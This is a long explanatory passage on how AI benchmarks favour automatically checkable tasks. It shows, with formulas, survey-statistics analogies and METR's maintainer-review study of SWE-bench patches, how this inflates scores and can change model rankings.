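# Selection bias toward verifiable tasks in AI capability and safety evaluation

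## What makes a task checkable, and why evaluations favour such tasks

Developers, researchers and governments judge AI systems largely by testing them. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation as a procedure that sets a system some tasks, checks what it did and turns the result into a score. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring that many groups reuse, so that different systems are given the same test. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark: code, mathematics with a known answer, games with a winner. People then use the scores to predict how AI systems will do on other kinds of work, including work that nobody could write a program to mark. If AI systems perform better on easily marked tasks than on other work, or behave differently on them, this selection bias toward verifiable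 tasks makes the scores misleading.

A programmer asks an AI system to fix a project that displays dates in late February wrongly. The project comes with unit tests, short programs that each run a piece of the code and compare its output with the expected one. After the system submits its change, the tests run for a few seconds and pass or fail. If a research manager instead asks the system whether the idea in a three-page proposal deserves two years of a team's time, no program can mark the reply. Experts could read it, but they would need hours, they might disagree, and they might all be wrong. Even the project's outcome would not show whether the answer was right, since a project can fail and still have been a good bet.

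The bug fix is a *checkable task*, called a "verifiable task" in much of the literature, because a program or an answer key can easily and reliably mark the result right or wrong. The unit tests are its *automatic grader*, a program that marks an output without human judgement. The manager's request is an *open-ended task*, which has no single correct result or has success criteria that nobody has fully specified. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, or the true quality, that an output's score should ideally reflect. For the bug fix, it is whether every date now displays properly and nothing else has broken, and the tests check only a sample of this. Systems that take on such jobs are usually *agents*, models that work in steps, running commands and reading the results before deciding what to do next.

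A task can be easy to check even when it is open-ended. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls a task closed-ended when the system picks from a set list of options and open-ended when it has to produce something new. The bug fix is open-ended by this definition, since the system writes new code. It is still easy to mark because many different fixes can pass the same tests.

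### Five properties of an easily verified task

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check, whereas adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is; a solution can be checked in seconds; many solutions can be checked at once; the check has little noise, so its result closely tracks the solution's quality; and the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

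The table applies these properties to the two requests above and to four of Wei's examples. Wei explicitly rates only the hexagon puzzle, as having all five properties. The other ratings are rough.

| Task | Agreed standard | Fast | Many at once | Low noise | Ranks solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 11 unit hexagons into the smallest outer hexagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition mathematics problem, with answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
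| Bug fix, with unit tests | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Depends on the tests | Barely |
| Fact-check every statement in an essay | Mostly | No | Only with more checkers | Fair | Roughly |
| Find out whether a new diet is healthy | Mostly | No, years | Hardly | Poor | Roughly |
| Judge whether a research direction is worth pursuing | No | No | No | Poor | Roughly |

Two of the rows mention an answer key and a set of unit tests. Without the key, the competition problem is much harder to mark. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Checkability therefore depends on both the task and what someone has prepared for marking it, so a task that is hard to check can become easy to check once someone does that preparation.

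Of the five properties, low noise is the one whose absence is easiest to miss. People notice when a check is slow, but if the unit tests never try a leap year, the grader can pass code that mishandles leap years, and the score looks as trustworthy as before. Wei therefore makes the coding example conditional on the test cases having ample coverage.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Wei's list describes the check, while *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, classifies tasks by the judgement they require. It places them on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. *Fuzzy* tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies,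 lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

Fuzzy tasks also differ in how easy they are to supervise, and this second distinction matters more than the first. Bowkis and colleagues count recognising a picture of a bus as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can tell by looking. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

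The word "systematically" matters there. An evaluator can average out judges' random mistakes by adding more judges, but if the judges lean the same way, adding more only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists of the 19th century widely accepted it without supporting evidence, so polling more of them in 1880 would not have helped. It was dislodged only by the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues also class the manager's question from the opening, whether a research direction is worth pursuing, as hard to supervise. Their main concern is the consequences for AI systems that do safety research.

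This distinction also explains how some fuzzy tasks became benchmarks. Carro and colleagues separate annotators, who label the test items before any system sees them, from evaluators, who judge a system's outputs afterwards. For ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, annotators labelled the pictures once, and since then a program has only had to compare labels. Recognising objects is still fuzzy, but the human judgement is now in the answer key. This works because people are good at recognising objects. If annotators labelled research proposals the same way, the key would record whatever they believed, including false beliefs such as the existence of the aether.

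### Why a task may be hard to check

"Hard to check" covers several obstacles, and an evaluator can buy a way past some of them only.

Sometimes the obstacle is the cost of checking. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei notes, but the facts can be found if someone pays for the hours. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges, who had decades of grading practice behind them, graded AI systems' solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, this went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was for a benchmark.

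Other results take a long time to arrive. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits a population. A business strategy is easier to judge after six months, once some of its predictions have come true or failed. Waiting costs little money, but AI developers replace their models within months, so few people still use the evaluated system by the time the results arrive.

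Time and money help less when the standard is disputed. Two good editors can read the same short story carefully and disagree about how good it is. Asking ten more editors would give a useful spread of opinion, but not a correct answer to grade against.

Some tasks are hard to check because their goal is unclear. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about collecting fuzzy tasks, distinguishes these from tasks where the goal is known but it is hard to tell whether the system reached it. A manager who asks for "a better sign-up page" may not know until they see the drafts whether they want more sign-ups or fewer complaints. Until then, the evaluator has no clear goal to mark against. Writing the goal down precisely would make the task checkable, but it would also remove the part that made it difficult.

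Arguments that nobody can follow are the hardest to check. Bowkis and colleagues expect that very capable systems may justify their answers with concepts foreign to human thought, or with rules of thumb drawn from more data than any person could read. A human reviewer would then be unable to find an error, even with unlimited time.

A task can also be hard to check because verifying it is unsafe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, concerns such tasks. For example, the direct way to learn whether a powerful system would misuse access to a power grid is to give it access and watch, which no responsible evaluator will do.

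Some tasks look uncheckable only because the systems attempting them are weak. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares 12 models, released over three years, on one research-reproduction task. The earliest models got so little right that a grader would have found nothing to give marks for, and someone who saw only those attempts might have concluded that the task could not be verified. Later models made partial progress that a grader could see.

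The manager's question about the research proposal involves at least three of these obstacles: expert time, years of delay, and disagreement over what counts as a worthwhile result. A finding about tasks that are merely expensive to mark is weak evidence about tasks like this one.

### Why evaluators choose checkable tasks anyway

The first reason evaluations favour checkable tasks is that marking them takes less work. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 models on a benchmark of 200 tasks, with five attempts at each task, producing 20,000 outputs. If an expert needs half an hour to read each one, marking takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person, and each new model adds 500 hours. Unit tests take work to write but almost none to rerun. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that benchmarks have to run automatically, quickly and often, which restricts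 them to "clean", close-ended tasks.

Some groups do have people read and judge a model's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new AI evaluations in late 2026 and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The result is informative, but the scoring took time from researchers who have little to spare.

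Checkable tasks are also attractive because their evaluations are easier to repeat. Epoch AI publishes its task definitions for several benchmarks in a form very close to the code it ran, so an outsider who doubts a score can rerun the test. Nobody can rerun an expert panel in the same way, because the experts have already seen the answers and might mark them differently on another day.

Fixed tests also make systems comparable across companies and years. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), this works because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across subjects that seem to have little in common. The index is also useful for detecting whether AI progress has sped up, according to the same essay. An acceleration would be very hard to detect from expert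 reviews by different people of different projects.

Automatic marking is also harder to dispute. Carro and colleagues warn that a language model acting as evaluator may favour outputs from its own model family, and that the order in which it sees two answers can affect its judgement. Unit tests have neither weakness. A company with a poor score can still dispute the choice of tasks or the quality of the tests, but it cannot claim that the marker was biased against its model's style.

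The history of the field lends some support to this last advantage. In 1987 the first speech-transcription benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, a result that helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin and started the current era of deep learning. Both results contradicted what many specialists believed, and a panel of those specialists might well have reached a verdict closer to their own views. Both episodes come from Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and still credits them with driving progress.

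Without checkable benchmarks, researchers would lose their easiest safeguard against relying on their own opinions. They would also find it harder to diagnose failures. When an agent fails at a long, messy project, researchers cannot tell why from the failure alone. Epoch AI defends narrow reasoning tests partly by arguing that they help show whether faulty reasoning was to blame.

Low cost, repeatability, comparability and resistance to dispute are strong reasons to favour checkable tasks, but they are all advantages to the person running the test. None of them depends on how common a task is in real work or how high its stakes are. Checkability also affects selection twice, first when someone designs a benchmark and again when others decide whether to adopt it. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four of the five properties, and that a benchmark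 without them would struggle to become popular. Evaluators could therefore end up relying mostly on tests that are easy to mark, even if they all want realistic ones.

### When a score supports a wider claim

Whether this selection bias does harm depends on what people conclude from the scores. It doesn't affect the claim that a system fixed 80% of 500 specific bugs, but it can affect the broader conclusion that the system can do a software engineer's job. That conclusion is about *target work*, the whole range of tasks or situations we want to learn about from an evaluation. Whether the score supports it depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure.

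Accurate marking does not guarantee construct validity. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long humans need for the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the tasks hardly grew harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. Even if every task were marked perfectly, a reader who saw only the time horizon would misjudge progress.

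*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* provides a useful test case for the bias toward checkable tasks. If human completion time captured everything that makes a task hard for an AI system, a clean two-hour task and a fuzzy two-hour task would have the same success rate, and an evaluator could pick the clean one without distorting the result. If fuzziness adds difficulty beyond completion time, a set of mostly clean tasks overstates what the system can do. Which of these is true is an empirical question. METR now includes more open-ended tasks in its suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

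Measuring this bias requires separating two quantities. The *task gap* is the difference between a system's true success rate on the checkable tasks and its true success rate on all the target work. The *grading gap* is the difference, on the same tasks, between the automatic grader's pass rate and the true success rate. Competition mathematics with a good answer key has almost no grading gap, but it may have an enormous task gap when used to estimate how well a system judges research proposals. A set of real bug reports with sloppy tests could easily have a small task gap and a large grading gap. Training can change both gaps, because developers also use automatic graders to decide which outputs to reward, and Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

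## How selection changes a score, in formulas and numbers

Suppose a model passes the unit tests on 80% of a benchmark's coding tasks, and a company wants to know how often it would succeed across all the tasks its engineers might give it. The grading gap and the task gap can each make the 80% misleading, and the total error is the sum of the two gaps.

For a task drawn at random from the target work, let Y be 1 if the model truly succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be 1 if the task is checkable and 0 if it is not. For a checkable task, let V be 1 if the automatic grader passes the model's output and 0 otherwise. E means "average" and the vertical bar means "among", so E[Y | S=1] is the true success rate among checkable tasks, and E[Y] is the true success rate over all the target work.

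The benchmark score is E[V | S=1], but the company wants E[Y]. Take the difference between them, then subtract and add back E[Y | S=1]:

E[V | S=1] − E[Y] = (E[V | S=1] − E[Y | S=1]) + (E[Y | S=1] − E[Y])

The first bracket on the right is the grading gap, and the second is the task gap.

The task gap has a simpler form. If p is the checkable share of the target work, the overall success rate is a weighted average, E[Y] = p × E[Y | S=1] + (1 − p) × E[Y | S=0]. Putting this into the second bracket gives:

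Task gap = (1 − p) × (E[Y | S=1] − E[Y | S=0])

The task gap is the share of the work that nobody can easily check, multiplied by the difference in success rates between work that is easy to check and work that isn't.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) applies it to surveys that reach only people with internet access. The bias is the share of people without access times the difference between the averages of people with and without it. In 2007, 54% of households in the European Union had access, from 19% in Bulgaria to 83% in the Netherlands. As access spread, the first factor shrank, but Bethlehem warned that the people still offline might differ more and more from everyone else, which would increase the second.

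Something similar could happen as people find ways to check more tasks. Suppose the checkable share grows from 20% to 50%, and only the most ambiguous work remains unchecked, so the difference in success rates grows from 20 points to 32. The task gap stays at 16 points.

The formulas assume that the benchmark is a fair sample of the checkable tasks, which is optimistic. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) audited ten widely reused benchmarks, mostly for recommendation, search and completing databases of facts. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they came from. For a benchmark like that, p should be the share of the target work that its tasks can represent, which may be much smaller than the checkable share.

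### A worked example

Here are two invented models. For both of them, 20% of the target work is checkable.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the grader on checkable tasks (the score) | 80% | 75% |
| Truly succeeds on checkable tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Truly succeeds on the other tasks | 40% | 50% |
| Truly succeeds on all the target work | 44% | 52% |
| Grading gap | 20 points | 15 points |
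| Task gap | 16 points | 8 points |

Model A's true rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%, so its score is 36 points too high. Better unit tests could remove 20 of those points. The other 16 would remain even with perfect tests, because they come from the choice of tasks.

Model B has the lower score but the higher true success rate, so a company that chose between the models by score would buy the worse one.

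Either gap can be negative. Overly strict tests reject correct code, which makes the grading gap negative. The task gap is negative when the benchmark is harder than the rest of the work. If olympiad problems make up 20% of the work and ordinary requests make up the other 80%, a model that solves 30% of the problems and 70% of the requests has a task gap of 0.8 × (30 − 70) = −32 points. Benchmark designers often select for difficulty. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, according to Li.

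The two gaps can also cancel. If a lenient grader adds 16 points and selecting harder tasks subtracts 16, the score equals the true rate by luck, and the match will end once someone fixes the grader.

Selection does not bias the average when success is equally common on both kinds of task, however small p is. Heckman (1977) makes the general point for economic data in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*. If whatever decides who enters a sample is unrelated to the outcome, the missing cases reduce precision but cause no bias. In Heckman's data, from a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, selection bias mattered for estimates of how much the women worked, but there was little evidence of it in estimates of their hourly wages. A benchmark could likewise give a fair estimate of how often a model writes working code but a poor estimate of how often it asks a sensible question before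 starting.

### Level, trend and ranking

A score can give the wrong *level* of success, the wrong *trend* from one model to the next, or the wrong *ranking* of two models. These errors can occur separately, so a score that is 36 points too high for every model still gives the correct trends and rankings.

The error in a trend is the change in the total gap. Suppose model A's successor passes the grader on 90% of checkable tasks and truly succeeds on 70% of them, but still succeeds on only 40% of the rest. Its score rises by 10 points, while its true success rate rises by 2, from 44% to 46%. If the successor instead matched model A on checkable tasks and succeeded on 50% of the rest, its true success rate would rise by 8 points and its score would not change.

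The ranking of two models reverses when the leader's total gap exceeds the other model's by more than the lead. Model A's gap is 36 points and model B's is 23. The 13-point difference is larger than A's 5-point lead, so the order reverses.

Li gives a formula for how fragile a lead is. If one model leads by L on the tasks a benchmark kept, and the benchmark left out a share W of all tasks, the overall ranking flips when the lead on the omitted tasks is smaller by more than L/W. Suppose the grader were perfect, so that model A's 5-point lead over model B was real. With W = 0.8, the threshold is 5/0.8 = 6.25 points, so B would come out ahead overall if it beat A by just over 1.25 points on the omitted open-ended tasks. The formula needs a metric that averages over tasks, so it would not work directly for METR's time horizon, which comes from a fitted curve.

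Li found little sign that selection changed rankings on two benchmarks. The first, WN18RR, tests models on missing links in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Li could test this because WordNet still holds the entries that the benchmark left out. Adding them back as possible answers reversed the order of one of 15 pairs of models. That reversal disappeared under another common metric, and also when Li reweighted the added entries to resemble the original ones in how many links they had. Li also compared 276 pairs of systems on SWE-bench Verified, 500 coding tasks that people picked from a larger set after checking that they were valid. Two pairs changed order between the selected tasks and the larger set, no more than a random selection would produce.

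These results suggest that selection changes rankings less than it changes scores. But every task in the coding comparison, selected or not, came with unit tests, so the comparison is good evidence about the effect of selecting among checkable tasks but weak evidence about whether a ranking carries over to work without tests.

Selection can also lower the scores of particular models. When designers drop the questions that most of a panel of models solve, each panel member helps remove questions it got right. In Li's simulations with the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, this lowered a member's score by about 4 points when the panel had 8 models and about 0.4 when it had 96, provided the designers scored the same answers they had used for filtering.

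### Why reweighting cannot reach the missing tasks

Pollsters who have interviewed too many graduates give each graduate less weight, and an evaluator can do the same with overrepresented tasks. Suppose a benchmark is 90% Python fixes and 10% database jobs, and a model succeeds on 85% of the Python fixes and 45% of the database jobs. Its score is 81%. If a company's work is split evenly between the two, the evaluator weights them equally and gets 65%, which is the right score for that company.

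Heckman's (2023) lecture slides, *Definition of Samples*, give the general rule that weighted data match the population when each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Choosing weights therefore means choosing which mix of tasks to average over. Fithian makes this point about METR's data, where counting every task equally and counting every family of similar tasks equally measure different things.

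Now suppose that 30% of the company's work consists of judging proposals, and that the benchmark has no such tasks. Under the rule, the evaluator would have to divide 30% by zero. No weight would help, because there is no result to multiply it by. Weighting each result by one over its chance of selection gives unbiased estimates only if every member of the population has a known chance of selection above zero. Bethlehem traces this condition to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, which founded the modern practice of weighting this way. Statisticians call a failure of the condition missing support.

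Checkable and open-ended tasks both come in every length, so an evaluator can reweight the checkable ones until their lengths match those of the target work. However, two of the assumptions this kind of correction needs are hard to satisfy together here. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) requires that inclusion be unrelated to the outcome once the recorded features are accounted for, and that every unit have some chance of inclusion. If length is the only feature, the evaluator has to assume that a two-hour proposal review is as hard for the model as a two-hour bug fix. If the evaluator adds ambiguity as a feature to make the first assumption believable, the second fails because the most ambiguous tasks have no checkable counterparts.

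Chen and colleagues conclude that correcting for units with no chance of inclusion requires extra information about those units. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) makes the same point more bluntly, describing the extension of a model to such units as a matter of subjective belief.

Heckman's 1977 paper instead corrects for selection by modeling it. In the standard example, economists see wages only for women who have jobs. Heckman adds a second equation for whether a woman works, and assumes that the unmeasured influences on wages and on working follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve. This assumption yields a correction term for the wage equation. The term is larger the less likely a woman was to work, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the method gives no finite correction for a kind of task that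 no benchmark could have included.

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, objects that such a model "trades one set of assumptions for another" even when it can be computed. The results are sensitive to the assumed shape of the distribution, which data on the selected cases cannot confirm for the unselected ones.

### What the score establishes without assumptions

Manski's alternative is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes except their possible range. A success rate has to lie between 0% and 100%. If the model failed every open-ended task, its overall rate would be p × E[Y | S=1], and if it succeeded at all of them, the rate would be higher by 1 − p. So:

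p × E[Y | S=1] ≤ E[Y] ≤ p × E[Y | S=1] + (1 − p)

For model A, the lower bound is 0.2 × 60% = 12% and the upper bound is 12% + 80% = 92%. The interval is 80 points wide because nobody checked 80% of the work, so running more checkable tasks would not narrow it.

Such bounds are more informative when less is missing. Manski applies them to a study of how many homeless people in Minneapolis had a home six months after they were first interviewed. The researchers had interviewed 106 men but could find only 64 of them again, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had one, the rate was 20%, and if all of them did, it was 59%. These bounds require no assumptions about why the men were missing.

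The bounds are less informative for trends and rankings. Manski shows that the bound on a difference between two groups is as wide as the two groups' bounds combined. If p = 0.2 and models A and B both truly succeed on 60% of checkable tasks, both have bounds of 12% to 92%, and the difference between them could be anything from 80 points in A's favour to 80 points in B's. When less than half of the target work is checkable, no pair of results can establish which model ranks higher. With p = 0.2, a model that succeeds on every checkable task has a true rate of at least 20%, and one that fails all of them could still have a true rate of 80%.

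These bounds start from the true success rate on checkable tasks, which an evaluator must also estimate and can do so by auditing the grader. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), limits on how often a grader errs imply limits on the true rate. Suppose an audit finds that between 70% and 80% of model A's passing solutions are correct, and that the tests never reject a correct one. The model's true success rate on checkable tasks is then between 56% and 64%. Because those tasks are only a fifth of the work, this uncertainty shifts the overall estimate by less than a percentage point either way.

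### Grading a sample of the open-ended tasks

The easiest way to narrow the interval is to grade a sample of the missing work. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 open-ended tasks at random from the target work, and experts judge that model A succeeds on 40 of them. The 95% margin of error for that share is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 9.6 points. Because open-ended tasks are 80% of the work, they add a margin of about 8 points to the overall rate. If we treat the 60% success rate on checkable tasks as known, the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%, plus or minus 8 points, which narrows the interval from 80 points to 16.

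Ranking the models requires more graded tasks. If model B succeeds on 50 of another 100 tasks, its estimated lead over A is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so A could still be the better model. Telling them apart would take about 190 graded tasks per model if the true rates match those in the table. Giving both models the same tasks usually lowers that number, because both then face the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

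The calculation assumes that cases are sampled at random. In practice, people tend to review the cases that someone complained about. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, imitated this with real conversations that users had rated. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others and analysed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

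The 2006 Dutch election shows the difference on a national scale. Three polls used online panels of volunteers and adjusted their results by weighting. Bethlehem reports that they missed each party's result by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats. A face-to-face survey of a random sample, about as large as the biggest of the three polls, missed by an average of 0.36 seats.

Language models could make the open-ended part easier to estimate. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) adds a language model's guesses about the missing outcomes to Manski-style bounds. In an experiment with partly simulated customer-service data, the guesses narrowed the bounds by about 89% on average. The method treats the guesses as a shadow variable, which means they may be inaccurate, but for outcomes of the same quality they must not depend on whether the outcome is missing.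 A model judge that scores open-ended answers higher than equally good checkable ones would violate that condition.

Expert grading has a similar weakness. The 8-point margin covers only random variation in which tasks the evaluator drew. It assumes the experts' verdicts are correct, which they may not be on hard-to-supervise tasks. If experts credit the model with 10 too many successes in every 100 tasks they grade, the overall estimate is 8 points too high, and grading more tasks doesn't reduce that error.

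## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

An evaluator can measure the gap between two grading methods directly by applying both to the same code. Software suits this because established projects already have maintainers who decide which changes are good enough to merge. METR has made this comparison twice. Its larger study used SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI coding agents for about 18 months.

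### How an issue becomes a graded task

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, where users report problems as *issues*. Someone who fixes an issue submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, usually with new unit tests that cover it. The project's *maintainers* review the change and either merge it into the project or ask for more work.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turned finished pull requests into tasks for AI. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and 850 of them come from the web framework Django, as Willison notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

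One Django issue is about login code that queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. A model gets the issue text and the repository from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The human patch added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

Two sets of tests then grade the model's patch, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The model sees neither set and succeeds only if every test passes.

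Some of the original tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three per task, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues.

The tests still came from the original pull requests, whose authors had written them to check one particular change. They can go wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a patch that passes the tests without being a true success, and a *false failure* is a good patch that fails them. Tasks on which the tests and the truth agree add nothing to the grading gap, so:

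Grading gap = share of false passes − share of false failures

Both shares are out of all tasks. If 30 of 100 patches are false passes and 10 are false failures, the score is only 20 points too high, even though the tests misjudged 40 patches.

### Eighteen tasks reviewed by hand

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, covered 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and 4 hours to resolve, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests. Its code passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

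METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches and asked whether a maintainer could merge each one without substantial extra work. The answer was no for all 15, including the four that had passed every test. The reviewers looked for five types of failure:

| Type of failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
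| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The tests were fairly good at catching errors in core functionality, which is what they were written to check. Core functionality was wrong in every patch that failed and in one of the four that passed. On the other four types of problem, the passing patches were about as bad as the failing ones, so a maintainer could have learned almost nothing about the documentation or style from the test results.

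The passing patches were still useful. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to bring one up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took.

Both projects are large and strict, and a smaller project might have accepted some of these patches unchanged. METR also picked issues with many tests, and such issues may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. The reviewers were METR's own staff, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

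### Four maintainers and 296 AI patches

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and models score about the same on those 95 as on the full set. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

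The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, where they normally review code. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch, although they might have recognised a human patch from the project's history or guessed that a patch was an AI's from its style. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because the first study had found tests missing from nearly every patch.

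The main analysis assumes the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

The four maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%, or about 32. An AI as good as the human contributors would therefore score about 68% with these reviewers, and comparing its raw acceptance rate with its test score would count the reviewers' strictness against it. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

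On average, test scores were 34.9 points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one, with a standard error of 2.7. Dividing the raw rate by 0.68 to adjust it therefore raised it by 10.7 points, so the average raw rate was about 23%.

| Average over the five models | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

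METR says that roughly half of the test-passing patches fall short of maintainers' standards even after the adjustment, but the averages in the table suggest a figure closer to four in ten.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the true rate only if maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one in ten of the bad patches that had passed the tests, the true rate would be about 29% and the gap about 28 points. The baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which the published standard error of 2.7 doesn't include. A baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the published standard error implies, but its direction isn't in doubt.

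The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches got at least 80% of the way. When METR counted every patch that got that far as a success, the AI models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. This suggests that fussiness about finishing touches doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected patches for bad style, for breaking other parts of the project, and for not fixing the issue at all. A patch that leaves the bug in place is a false pass whatever the score is meant to show, but a clumsy patch that fixes the bug is a false pass only if the score is meant to show that the model writes code a project would accept.

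The mix of reasons why patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faulty core functionality. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where the earlier model had failed the tests, it failed only on code quality, which counts as a large gain when patches are scored by tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

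GPT-5's code quality was much lower than the Anthropic models'. METR converted the results into time horizons. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models when graded by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied with the oldest model when graded by the maintainers, at 2 minutes. These conversions are noisy, but they suggest that changing the grader can change how models rank as well as their scores.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, which wasn't the leading model when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the gap narrowed. The gap itself appears in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

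Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were unable to write mergeable code. The maintainers judged old issues without the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24 points come from a generation of models that developers have since replaced several times.

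### Correct patches that the tests reject

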